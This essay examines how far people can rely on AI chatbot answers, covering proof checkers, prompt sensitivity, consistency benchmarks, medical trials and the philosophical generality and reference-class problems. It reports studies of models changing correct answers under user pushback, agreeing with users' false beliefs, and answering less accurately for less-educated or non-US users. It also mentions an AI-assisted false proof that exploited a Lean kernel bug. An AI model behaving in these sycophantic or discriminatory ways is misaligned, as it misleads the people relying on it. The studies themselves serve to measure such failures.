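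The checker can also have faults. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian quotes the developers as saying they pushed a fix one hour after the bug was reported. According to Lean's release notes (2026), a separate checker called nanoda didn't have this bug. But Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both the bug in Lean and a different one in nanoda, which nanoda's developers have also fixed.

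A presentation from Lean (2026) lists several such checkers and notes that disagreements between them expose bugs that a single checker would miss. Checkers that expose each other's bugs in this way have the independence that Reynolds requires.

Somebody also has to run the check. Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which had 13 million lines of code. The author's computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most people who believe that the proof passed are relying on somebody's testimony, though that testimony is much easier to confirm than a proof of that length.

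Companies can build checks into their systems. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how Axiom's system translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and develops a proof, while a separate checker verifies every step. Mathematicians then write an explanation to accompany the proof. Wording could still matter during translation, because the checker can't verify that the formal problem is the one the researchers had in mind.

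### Questions outside the range

The main objection to regarding a chatbot as an instrument is that, unlike a thermometer, it doesn't have a narrow range that its user can know. It accepts any question, and often answers just as fluently outside the range in which it is accurate. That range may also depend on things the user can't see. Someone using a thermometer can tell a patient from an oven, but the user in the drug example doesn't realise that the question contains a false assumption.

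Defenders can reply that testers can find a chatbot's range and developers can declare it. OpenAI did something like this with its mathematics papers. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that OpenAI cautioned in its notes on the release that some unformalised findings may contain errors. Readers can apply that warning by looking for Lean code and, with more effort, checking what the code proves. The warning covered all three withdrawn papers.

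A similar warning would be less useful for the drug chatbot. "Accurate unless your question contains a mistake" doesn't help someone who is unaware of the mistake. The developer would have to describe the range in terms that users can apply, for instance by telling them to ask first whether two medicines are safe together. Or the software could apply the limit itself, as many digital scales do when they show an error message because the weight is too great. A chatbot's software could check the assumptions in a question against a drug database before the model answers.

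Reynolds describes a system that already works somewhat like this. Anthropic's coding agent sends each proposed action to a separate classifier, which blocks those it classifies as destructive or irreversible. The classifier can stop an action even when the model has detected no problem. But it checks for safety, not truth, and nobody has measured whether it tends to miss the same problems as the model.

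A language model's working range is also harder to test than a thermometer's. Temperatures lie on a single scale, so a thermometer that is accurate at 36 °C and 38 °C will almost certainly be accurate at 37 °C. Questions have no such order, and a chatbot may answer two drug questions correctly but get a third wrong, although a pharmacist would consider all three equally easy. Testers can therefore declare a range only for questions similar enough to the ones they tried. How similar the questions must be depends on how much a change of wording or context affects the answers.

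## How far accuracy shifts with wording and context

Trivial formatting changes could sharply reduce the accuracy of early language models. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar and colleagues changed only details such as the spacing, capitalization and punctuation of prompts. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a small open model, varied by up to 76 percentage points between formats.

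Newer models are more consistent, and the stronger models in a family tend to be the most consistent. In Vardi and Sedoc's reruns and rewordings, gpt-5.6-sol changed 25 of its 100 recommendations, the weaker gpt-5.4-mini changed 47, and gpt-4.1-nano changed 78. These figures combine the effects of chance and wording.

### Whether the scoring exaggerates the effect

Hua and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact? Rethinking Prompt Sensitivity in Evaluating LLMs* (2025) that some of the variation in older studies may come from how testers marked the answers. Many test programs look for an exact string, such as "B". If a new prompt format leads a model to write "the second option" instead, the program marks a correct answer wrong. Other programs only compare the probabilities that the model assigns to each option, without checking a written answer.

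Hua and colleagues tried 12 prompt templates on seven models and six test sets, and had a language model judge whether each answer meant the right thing. Accuracy then varied much less between templates, and the models' ranking changed less too. This is a good reason to distrust the largest figures from the early work on formats, but it doesn't explain cases where a new wording changes the answer's content, for example from "take them at night" to "don't take them together".

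On some questions, models are more consistent than people. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which compares models with human survey respondents, reports that people gave the same answer to different paraphrases of a question about 85% of the time on the ValueConsistency test. One model did so about 90% of the time, and the other eight did so every time. The order of the options had more varied effects. When the testers reversed the options in a question about attention to politics, the share of people choosing a given category fell by 4.4 percentage points. The share changed by half a point or less for three of the models, but by 10.6 points for one from Mistral. Survey questions like these have no correct answers, so perfect consistency on them is weak evidence that a model is consistent on factual questions.

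### Right once and right every time

The most informative recent results on questions with correct answers come from Google DeepMind. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 24 November 2026) reports results for 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. Of these questions, 316 include images and 228 are text only (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). In one, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word on a pictured neon sign.

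The questions in Google DeepMind's "Humanity's First Exam" come in 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but require the same reasoning. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly four times each, for a total of 16 right answers (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The models had no system prompt, web search or code to help them.

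On a single try, the five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly, but under the strict rule they averaged 85.8%. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% under the strict rule. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got 80.5% under the strict rule, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7%.

The top five models solved every family at least once in several tries. Even the weakest model solved nearly all of them at least once, although it got only 18.6% right on every try. The models therefore usually had the ability to answer correctly, but didn't do so every time.

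The two scores together also show that Astra's errors are concentrated in relatively few families. If each answer had the same independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, Astra would get all 16 answers right in only about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70), but it did so in 92.4%. A user would therefore usually ask a question from a family that Astra always gets right, and occasionally one from a family that it gets right only on some tries or in some versions.

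About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects. Longer reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text and symbols. Someone who only types questions can therefore expect fewer of these errors than the overall scores suggest.

The scores also don't estimate how often models fail on everyday questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted failures that would look absurd. People make mistakes on these questions too. According to Faisal, human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, well below the best models. A person with that accuracy would probably also make at least one mistake in 16 answers.

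A model can fail a family of question variants by chance, because the wording changed, or because a variant is a slightly different question. The strict score combines all three, so it can't show how much of the shortfall comes from wording alone.

### False assumptions and pushback

*When helpfulness backfires* (2025), by Shan Chen and colleagues, tested whether five models would act on requests that treated a brand-name drug and its generic equivalent as different medicines. One request said that Tylenol had new side effects and asked for a note telling people to take acetaminophen instead, which makes no sense because acetaminophen is Tylenol's active ingredient. Some of the models complied every time, even though they could match the two names when asked. They refused much more often when the prompt told them that they could reject the request and reminded them to recall the relevant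 facts first.

Those models are now old, but the problem hasn't disappeared. Kelly and colleagues began by collecting elementary errors that people had posted on social media after recent releases of leading models. Questions with false premises were one of the five main groups.

A user can also introduce a mistake by challenging an answer the model has already given. Fanous and colleagues, in *SycEval* (2025), challenged answers by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to questions in mathematics and medicine. The models changed their answers in the direction of the challenge in about 58% of cases. They went from wrong to right in about 44% of all cases and from right to wrong in about 15%. A user who doesn't already know the right answer can't tell whether the model has corrected a mistake or made one.

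### Long conversations and different users

People often explain what they want over several messages. Laban and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, simulated this by splitting complete instructions for tasks such as writing code into pieces and giving a model one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower than when the model received the full instructions at once.

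Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The models' best results on a task fell only modestly, while the gap between their best and worst results more than doubled. Models tended to guess at missing details early, propose a full solution and then stick to it even when later messages contradicted the guess. Reasoning models did no better. Performance almost fully recovered when the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, so the order of the information mattered more than its wording.

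Information about the user can also affect a model's accuracy. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan and colleagues paired factual questions with short descriptions of the user. Three leading models of the time answered less accurately when the description presented the user as less educated, less fluent in English or from outside the United States.

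Accuracy also depends on the language of the question. *Better to Ask in English* (Jin et al., 2023) found that early chatbots gave worse answers to health questions in Spanish, Chinese and Hindi than in English. The gap has narrowed for widely used languages, but not for all languages. In OpenAI's 2025 tests on translated exam questions, GPT-5 scored about 90% in Hindi and 80% in Yoruba.

Developers can also change a model's accuracy by changing its tone. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to give warmer replies. Error rates on tasks involving medical advice, factual questions and conspiracy theories rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warmer models were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard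 tests of ability hardly changed, so those tests would not have revealed the higher error rates.

### Medical scenarios with and without a patient

In most of these experiments, a researcher decides what the model reads, but in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) let members of the public decide. Their randomised trial had 1,298 participants in the UK, who imagined themselves in one or two of ten medical situations. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used their usual methods, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

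The researchers also gave each full scenario directly to the models, which named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models. The models alone were right about what to do 56.3% of the time, while people using them were right less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

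The transcripts show that much of the loss happened before anyone had to decide whether to believe the model:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Llama 3 did best when given the full scenario and Command R+ did best in conversation, although the margins of error for the conversations overlap. The remaining drop, from roughly 69% to under 34.5%, came from participants who didn't include a relevant condition in their final answers even when the model had mentioned one.

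Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model began with correct suggestions, then added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. Two other participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

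Exam scores would not have predicted these results. The researchers tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and the models sometimes scored above 80% where participants succeeded less than 20% of the time. Simulated patients, played by a language model, did better than the real participants, and their results only weakly predicted the participants' results.

All three models date from 2024, and later ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms. The participants were also acting out a situation, and people who are really ill may describe their symptoms differently. But the trial shows that models can be far less accurate on the questions people actually ask than on complete, well-written ones.

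### How much of the error comes from the prompt

The best argument for treating wording as a minor problem comes from *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026), which compared wording with other sources of error. Hardy and Kim had 16 models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons under several kinds of prompt. They defined the error in each rating as the squared difference between the model's score and a measure of how much the teacher's pupils had learned. They then estimated how much of the variation in these errors came from the model, the prompt, the aspect of teaching being rated, the lesson and combinations of these.

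The prompt alone accounted for a median of 2% of the variation, and the choice of model for 7%. The estimate for the prompt is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 58%. If the 2% figure is right, no prompt was much better or worse than the others across all the models and lessons.

A prompt can have a small average effect and still change a particular answer. Suppose one prompt makes a model misjudge lesson A and another makes it misjudge lesson B. The two prompts are equally good on average, but the result for each lesson depends on which one the tester uses. Hardy and Kim found a similar pattern. The combination of model, prompt and lesson accounted for 14% of the variation, seven times as much as the prompt alone. Another 24% was a mix of random noise and the combined effect of all four factors.

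The small figure is therefore useful to a developer hoping a better prompt will fix a model everywhere, because it suggests that none will. It is much less reassuring to someone with a single question. Rating lessons is also quite unlike answering factual questions, and the prompts were examples of different prompting techniques rather than the many ways ordinary users might ask the same question.

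### A certificate based on four kinds of test

Measuring accuracy normally requires an answer key, which a person with a new question doesn't have. Vardi and Sedoc turn their reruns, rewordings, narrower questions and broader or related questions into what they call a reliance certificate. It puts each recommendation in one of four categories:

- **No warrant:** the recommendation changes when testers rerun or reword the question.
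- **Conditional warrant:** it survives that, but changes in some narrower situation.
- **Basic warrant:** it also holds in the narrower situations, but changes in some broader or related one.
- **Strong warrant:** it never changes.

The order of the tests matters because a recommendation that changes under even one rewording gets no warrant, however well it does on the later tests.

To test whether the categories are meaningful, Vardi and Sedoc asked about 21 people each of the same 100 questions. They measured agreement as the difference between the numbers choosing each option, divided by the total, so a 15 to 5 split scores 0.5. People agreed more on questions where the model's recommendation was in a higher category. The correlation was between 0.37 and 0.59 for six of the seven models, but only 0.15 for llama-3.1-8b.

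A second test is more informative because popular opinion can be wrong. For another 40 questions, experts had said in advance which category each recommendation should get and, for 30 of them, which option was better. Every recommendation on those 30 that passed the reruns and rewordings matched the experts' choice. The categories matched the experts' exactly on only 30% to 60% of the 40 questions, depending on the model.

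Thirty questions are too few to show that stable recommendations are nearly always right. People who compared a sample of the rewordings with the original questions judged them equally broad 78.5% of the time, so some recommendations may have failed because the rewording changed the question's meaning. An incomplete set of tests can instead leave a recommendation's category too high, because a wording that nobody tries can't lower it.

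### Consistency after an irrelevant sentence

In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) leave the question unchanged but put a sentence before it that is on the same general topic and has no bearing on the answer. For example, before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace, they add a remark about tourists at an ancient castle. This avoids a weakness of paraphrase tests, in which the program that rewrites a question may accidentally change its meaning.

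They draw 30 answers to the original question and 30 to versions with an added sentence, then compare the two sets. Their measure, cross-contextual consistency or C3, is

C3 = 1 − *D*,

where *D* is the distance between the two distributions of answers on a scale from 0 to 1. In a simplified, invented case, a chatbot calls two medicines dangerous together in 27 of 30 answers to the original question and in 15 of 30 after an irrelevant sentence. The share falls from 90% to 50%. If *D* is simply the difference between the shares, it is 0.4 and C3 is 0.6. Wu and colleagues use a more general distance that also works for long answers and computer code.

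The tests covered 16 models on six sets of questions, and another 10 models on one of the sets. The results below, averaged over the 16 models, give the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A result of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Questions | C3 | Agreement between reruns | Agreement between paraphrases | The model's stated confidence |
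|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
| Short factual questions | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |
| High-school statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |

In each case, C3 was the best guide to whether an answer was right, but it was usually only slightly better than rerunning the question. The subject made a much bigger difference. C3 separated right answers from wrong ones well on arithmetic but did little better than chance on high-school statistics.

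The formula also gives a perfect C3 to a model that guesses at random both with and without the extra sentence, because its answers have the same distribution both times and the distance between the two is zero. To notice the guessing, testers would have to check the agreement between reruns as well.

### Why a consistent answer can still be wrong

Wu and colleagues sorted the questions by how accurately and how consistently the models answered them. They call questions with consistent answers but low accuracy "biased", and many of the high-school statistics questions fell into this group. They suggest that the models had learned common misconceptions in training. If so, a consistency test gives a misconception the same score as a well-known fact, because the model repeats both however the tester varies the prompt.

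Different models can share a mistake too. Hardy and Kim found that when three models gave a lesson the same rating, that rating was often an even worse guide to how much the pupils learned.

In the drug example, the user mistakenly assumes that the medicines are fine together. Faithfully rewording the question keeps that assumption, and so does putting a sentence about pharmacies in front of it. If the chatbot goes along with the assumption every time, it can pass the reruns and rewordings in the certificate and get a perfect C3. To expose the error, a tester would have to remove the assumption from the question, and the new version would no longer count as a rewording.

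## Which set of cases should fix the reliability figure

In the invented drug test, five accuracy figures apply to the user's question: 92% for all questions, 88% for drug interaction questions, 78% for interaction questions in lay wording, 55% for those that also contain a false assumption, and 95% for one prompt run repeatedly. If a reliable process must be right at least 80% of the time, for example, the user's belief is justified according to three of these figures and unjustified according to the other two.

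### One belief, many types of process

Conee and Feldman (1998) describe the same problem for human beliefs in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. Smith looks out of a window, sees a maple tree and believes that there is a maple near the house. The events in her eyes and brain that produced this belief happened only once, so they have no success rate. A reliabilist therefore has to measure the reliability of a type of process to which those events belong. But they belong to countless types, such as forming a belief by sight, identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction. The last type is generally unreliable because most solid obstructions, unlike Smith's window, are not transparent.

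Until reliabilists say which type counts, their theory has no verdict on Smith's belief or on anyone else's. Conee and Feldman therefore call it "radically incomplete", and they make three demands on any solution:

- It must be principled. A general rule has to choose the type, not a fresh decision in each case. Otherwise reliabilists would be like someone who explains that "the suitable type of horse" wins races, and decides which horses were suitable after seeing the results.
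- It must give sensible verdicts. The types it chooses should be reliable when the beliefs are justified and unreliable when they aren't.
- It must remain reliabilist. A rule that sorted beliefs into "based on adequate evidence" and "based on inadequate evidence" might give sensible verdicts, but the evidence would be doing all the work.

Reliabilists also have to say which situations they use to measure a process type's success. Conee and Feldman borrow an answer from William Alston, who counts a wide range of the situations "we typically encounter", but they note that it is unclear who "we" are. This matters for a chatbot because pharmacists and patients typically ask it different questions.

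### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

A description can be so broad that it covers beliefs of obviously different quality, which Feldman called the no-distinction problem. "Asking an AI" has this problem because it covers both a question about the capital of France and a leading question about two medicines, whether put to a chatbot from 2023 or to one from last week. If this were the relevant type, a person who believed all the answers would be equally justified in believing each of them. "Asking this chatbot" is better, but the chatbot's 92% figure still comes mostly from questions quite unlike the user's.

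The other extreme is what Feldman called the single-case problem. Suppose the developer freezes the model, and testers turn off random sampling, eliminate rounding differences and send one fixed prompt. The model gives the same answer every time, so its score is either 100% or 0%. Calling the belief reliable then adds nothing to calling it true. The 95% in the invented test comes close to this, since only chance variation keeps it below 100%.

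Very narrow types can also make a lucky guess look like expertise. In another of Conee and Feldman's examples, Smith and Jones both see the notches on the edge of a leaf and conclude that the tree is an elm. Smith knows what elms look like. Jones divides the number of notches by six, gets nine, and thinks nine is the magic number for elms. Only elms have leaves like this, so the type "believing that a tree is an elm after seeing exactly these notches" is perfectly reliable for both of them. Similarly, a chatbot could answer one exact prompt correctly every time because of an accidental association with a brand name.

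### Letting context choose

Mark Heller thinks the demand for a fixed rule is unreasonable. People use the word "reliable" every day without one, and Heller argues that the context in which someone uses the word determines the relevant type. A developer comparing two versions of the chatbot may mean the 92% figure, while a pharmacist worried about misinformed patients may mean the 55% figure. Both can therefore be right when the developer calls the chatbot reliable and the pharmacist denies it.

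Conee and Feldman agree that context affects how high the standard is, but they doubt that it usually picks out one type. In their example of a case where it does, a man says he has three ways to start his old car: rolling it downhill, jump-starting it, and praying before he turns the key. He says only the first two usually work. If he then jump-starts the car and calls the process reliable, everyone knows which type he means because he has just listed the types, which speakers rarely do.

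Speakers can also have the wrong type in mind. Jones sees Smith name a bird after a brief glimpse in poor light, and denies that Smith knows what it is. But Smith recognised the bird by its song, so she does know, whichever type Jones had in mind.

A friend of the chatbot's user might make a similar mistake. If the friend says "it's good on drug interactions", the relevant figure in that context is probably 88%, although neither of them has noticed the false assumption. Heller's proposal works better once somebody has published a table of results, because people can then say which figure they mean, but it doesn't determine which figure they should care about.

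### Dividing the cases until nothing makes a difference

James Beebe's proposal, published in 2004, uses statistics to choose the type. Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, explain that it has two steps. Beebe first requires all the members of a type to solve the same kind of information-processing problem, by the same procedure, in systems with the same basic cognitive abilities. He then divides the type by any feature that changes the probability of a true belief. In symbols, a feature *F* is statistically relevant to a type *T* if

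P(true | *T* and *F*) ≠ P(true | *T*).

For Beebe, the relevant type is the broadest one that contains the case and within which no further feature affects reliability. When someone identifies an object by sight, distance and light affect accuracy, so he includes them in the type. The day of the week presumably doesn't, so he leaves it out.

This seems to suit the drug example well. Asking about interactions, using lay wording and making a false assumption each lower the chatbot's accuracy further, so Beebe would go down the table to 55%. But if the chatbot nearly always gets the same 33 of those 60 questions right and the other 27 wrong, he would have to divide the questions further, because splitting them into these two groups changes the probability of a right answer from 55% to almost 100% or almost 0%.

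Dutant and Olsson prove that the proposal either fails to give a definite result or counts a belief as reliably formed exactly when it is true. The second outcome follows if we allow "produces a true belief" as a feature, because it divides every type that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, leaving only types that are always right or always wrong. Beebe's defenders could exclude such features, but they would need a principled way to decide which ones. Dutant and Olsson find serious problems with the amendments they consider, including a restriction to natural kinds. Tolly (2019) argues against a later repair in *Rejecting the New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*.

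Testers can still use Beebe's idea to search for features that matter, as long as they stop when a group becomes too small to measure. But then the stopping point depends on how many questions they have tested, and it would be odd if a user's belief became less justified because a laboratory had doubled its test set.

### Evidence, algorithms and ordinary judgement

Juan Comesaña's solution starts from the fact that people base their beliefs on evidence. Tolly, who builds on this solution in another paper, describes Comesaña's relevant types as pairs of content and evidence, such as believing that two medicines are dangerous together because a chatbot says so. The user's evidence includes the answer and the question as typed, but not the fact that the question's assumption is false. The 55% figure therefore describes a class of cases that the user's evidence doesn't identify.

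A class that fits the evidence better is lay questions that are about interactions and contain an assumption the user hasn't checked, true or false. The table has no row for this class, but suppose 20 of the other 340 lay questions contain a true assumption and the chatbot answers 19 of them correctly. Adding the 60 questions with false assumptions gives 80, of which the chatbot answers 52 correctly, or 65%.

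But including the content of the belief brings back the problem with Sosa's definition of safety. If two medicines are dangerous together, everyone who believes this is right, so the type is perfectly reliable even if the chatbot gives its warnings at random. Conee and Feldman raise the same problem for any type that can lead only to one necessary truth. To avoid it, we would have to count beliefs about other medicines too and decide how similar they need to be.

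Jack Lyons proposes that an algorithm and its parameters determine the type. The algorithm is the detailed procedure that turns inputs into outputs, and the parameters are psychological variables that affect how it runs. Lyons developed this scheme for human minds, so when someone uses a chatbot, it would mainly describe how that person reads and accepts an answer. If we extend it to the model, all 10,000 questions belong to one type, with an accuracy of 92%, because the same program computes every answer and the wording of a question is just an input. A system that used a different procedure for some questions, such as looking up drug names in a database, would have more than one type.

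Inputs and parameters are also hard to separate in a language model. The system prompt and the earlier conversation can change how the model handles a question, as a parameter would, but they reach the model as text along with the question. If everything in that text counts as a parameter, the type again covers only a single prompt.

In *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem*, Olsson (2016) looks to ordinary judgement instead. Olsson thinks Conee and Feldman's most interesting claim is their prediction that people will agree about which beliefs are justified but not about which are reliably formed. To test this, Olsson suggests showing two groups about twenty film clips of people forming beliefs. One group would say whether each belief was justified, and the other would say whether the person had acquired it reliably. If the two groups' verdicts matched, that would be evidence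 that reliabilism captures the everyday idea of justification, even though nobody had stated a rule for choosing types of belief-forming process.

Olsson is optimistic about the result because of work in cognitive psychology, but in an earlier paper, *The Generality Problem Naturalized* (2011), he concedes that philosophers can't settle it without more experiments. If people watched a clip of the drug user, they might well agree on a description like "asking a chatbot about medicines", which would select the 88% figure. Their agreement would show how people think about reliability, but it wouldn't make 88% a good guide to the answer, because people who don't know that wording matters would leave it out of their description. Olsson might accept this, since he says reliabilists don't usually offer their theory as a method for deciding what to believe.

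### Whether every theory has the problem

Some philosophers reply that reliabilists are no worse off than anyone else, since this is what Michael Bishop calls "everybody's problem". Comesaña argues that many theories of justification share it, including Conee and Feldman's own evidentialism, according to which a belief is justified if it fits the person's evidence.

The drug example supports this reply. An evidentialist has to say how strongly "the chatbot said so" supports the claim that two medicines interact. That seems to depend on how often such statements are true, and so on which statements we count. The evidentialist could answer that only the user's information matters, but then a user who has heard only of the 92% figure could be fully justified in believing an answer from a class in which nearly half the answers are wrong.

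Theories based on safety and sensitivity have the problem too, because what they imply about a belief depends on how broadly we describe its basis. Baker-Hytch's *Complexly Based Beliefs and the Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (2018) gives the example of Lizzie, who believes that it is raining because her trustworthy roommate Laura has just come in from the rain and told her so. Her belief counts as much safer if we describe her method as trusting Laura about weather Laura has just seen than if we describe it as trusting testimony in general.

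If the reply is right, the generality problem is no reason to prefer another theory to reliabilism, but the user still doesn't know which reliability figure to apply.

### The same problem in probability

Statisticians and philosophers of probability call their version of this the reference class problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) gives the example of the actor Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. The figure presumably came from data about women with a particular genetic mutation, and doctors who had put her in a different category would have given a different figure. Höltgen argues that every probability, even that of rolling a six with a fair die, depends in this way on a simplified description of the case. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem affects all the main accounts of probability,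 not just those that define it as a frequency.

Hans Reichenbach's rule was to use the narrowest class for which there are adequate data. In the drug example, this would be the lay questions with false assumptions, if 60 questions are enough. The chatbot got 33 of the 60 right, so the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on such questions is about 42% to 67%. The interval for the whole test is much narrower, about 91.5% to 92.5%, but it doesn't measure accuracy on the kind of question the user asked. Narrowing the class further soon leaves too few questions for a useful figure. If only four of the 60 questions were about the user's own two medicines and the chatbot got one right, its score of 25% would be very weak evidence of its accuracy on questions about them.

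Reichenbach's rule also gives no answer when two classes overlap but neither contains the other. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses such a case. Of a thousand people at a rodeo, only ten paid. Ten of the attendees are Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout, so there are no data on others like him. The probability that he failed to pay is 99% if we count everyone, 10% if we count only Scouts and about 33% if we count only Canadians.

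The user asking about the two medicines could easily be in Alfred's position. Suppose the test also contains 20 questions about these medicines in various wordings, and the chatbot gets 18 right. The user's question then belongs both to this class, where accuracy is 90%, and to another where it is 55%, and neither class is narrower than the other.

### Making many predictions at once

Roth and Tolbert accept that statistics can't settle a single case like Alfred's. They argue that the problem is less serious for a program that makes predictions about many cases, because we can test its predictions against many groups at once. Such a program could estimate the probability that each of a chatbot's answers is right.

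The standard they use is multicalibration, which Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018. Testers choose a collection of groups, which may overlap, and a tolerance *ε*. For each group *S*, they compare the program's average stated confidence with the share of answers that are right. The program is multicalibrated if, in every group in the collection,

|average stated confidence in *S* − share right in *S*| ≤ *ε*.

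A program that always claims 92% shows why this is stricter than ordinary calibration. Its claim is exactly right for the test as a whole. It also passes the usual test of looking at all the answers with the same stated confidence, because every answer has the same one. The smaller groups reveal the problem:

| Group | Stated confidence | Share right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 92% | 92% | 0 points |
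| Drug interactions | 92% | 88% | 4 points |
| Drug interactions in lay wording | 92% | 78% | 14 points |
| Lay wording with a false assumption | 92% | 55% | 37 points |

With a tolerance of five points, the program fails on the bottom two groups. Testers can repair it by lowering its stated confidence on the 60 questions with false assumptions to 55%. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, its average squared error on those questions falls from 0.384 to 0.248. Testers can then repair the next group that fails. Each such repair lowers the program's total squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the repairs must eventually end.

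Testers don't have to pick one reference class, because they can include every group they can measure. Two programs could still pass the tests for every chosen group but disagree about individual questions. Roth and Tolbert suggest using the disagreement to find a new group. Suppose that for many questions one program assigns a confidence of 88% and the other 60%. Testers treat these questions as a group and mark the answers. Whatever share is right, at least one program must be off by 14 points or more, so testers can correct it and look for the next disagreement.

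This process ends fairly quickly. In Roth and Tolbert's example, two programs start with an average squared error of at most 0.1, and the goal is agreement to within five points on 95% of cases. Ignoring constant factors, that takes about 800 rounds and 34,000 marked cases. After the procedure, two programs can't disagree widely on a large share of the questions, but they may still disagree on a few, and the user's question could be one of them.

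Agreement between programs isn't enough to find every important group either. If both programs give 78% for every lay question about interactions, whether or not it contains a false assumption, their figures will always match for those questions, and the procedure won't reveal the group at 55%. Someone has to think of that group and mark enough answers in it. Software then has to detect false assumptions in users' questions, which requires some knowledge about drugs. Even a correct figure of 55% for the group doesn't show the user whether this question is one of the 33 or one of the 27.

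### Whether an overall accuracy rate makes sense

Magnus thinks it makes no sense to give a chatbot a single percentage of true outputs. The rate would differ between chatbots, so we couldn't infer Gemini's from ChatGPT's. It would also change over time, because developers keep adjusting their products. If a chatbot stops giving a terrible answer after people publicly mock it, the chatbot may have improved in general, or its developer may have fixed only that answer. Accuracy also depends on the topic and on subtle features of the prompt. Magnus concludes that we shouldn't treat the question of reliability as purely empirical, and turns to how readers evaluate sources.

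Magnus is right that one figure can't describe a chatbot in all its uses, but that is a reason to state what each figure covers rather than to stop measuring. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses methods from engineering to define reliability relative to a pattern of use, a definition of failure and a way of scoring answers. It allows separate figures for separate domains and treats none of them as a fixed property of the model.

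The reliability figure can vary widely with the mix of questions. Suppose a hospital's staff put 95% of their interaction questions in professional wording and the rest in lay wording without false assumptions. At the rates in the invented test, the chatbot would be right about 94% of the time. If patients used the same chatbot through an app, always in lay wording, and 30% of their questions contained a false assumption, it would be right about 74% of the time. The rates for the separate groups are enough to calculate a figure for any new mix, provided the new questions in each group are like the ones in the test.

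Frequent updates are harder to deal with. Testers can put a date and a version on their results, but users often don't know which version they are using. If a developer has fixed particular answers from an old test, only new questions can show whether the fix has affected other answers. The engineering approach also assumes that tasks are independent. The 2025 paper leaves out long conversations and agents that rely on memory or tools, where an early mistake can affect everything that follows. Magnus's doubts are therefore strongest for a chatbot that changes often and works through long tasks.

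### Describing a process by how it can be corrected

*Grounding Without Corrective Control* proposes choosing process descriptions before anyone sees the results, and describing an arrangement by the ways in which facts can reach and correct its answers. "Answers medical questions reliably" is then a poor description, because it might lead someone who has seen good answers about published guidelines to trust a chatbot about a particular patient's condition, which nobody has measured. "Answers from retrieved guidelines, with these records and these checks" is better because it indicates which new questions the track record should apply to. Reynolds names the generality problem and accepts that if the routes of correction don't help to predict results on new cases or to choose improvements, they have no special claim to define the process.

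This partly meets Conee and Feldman's demands, because the rule is general and refers to how the arrangement works, not to whether its answers are justified. Reynolds also wants researchers to declare in advance the target, the task and what counts as failure, so that nobody can redescribe the process after it has failed.

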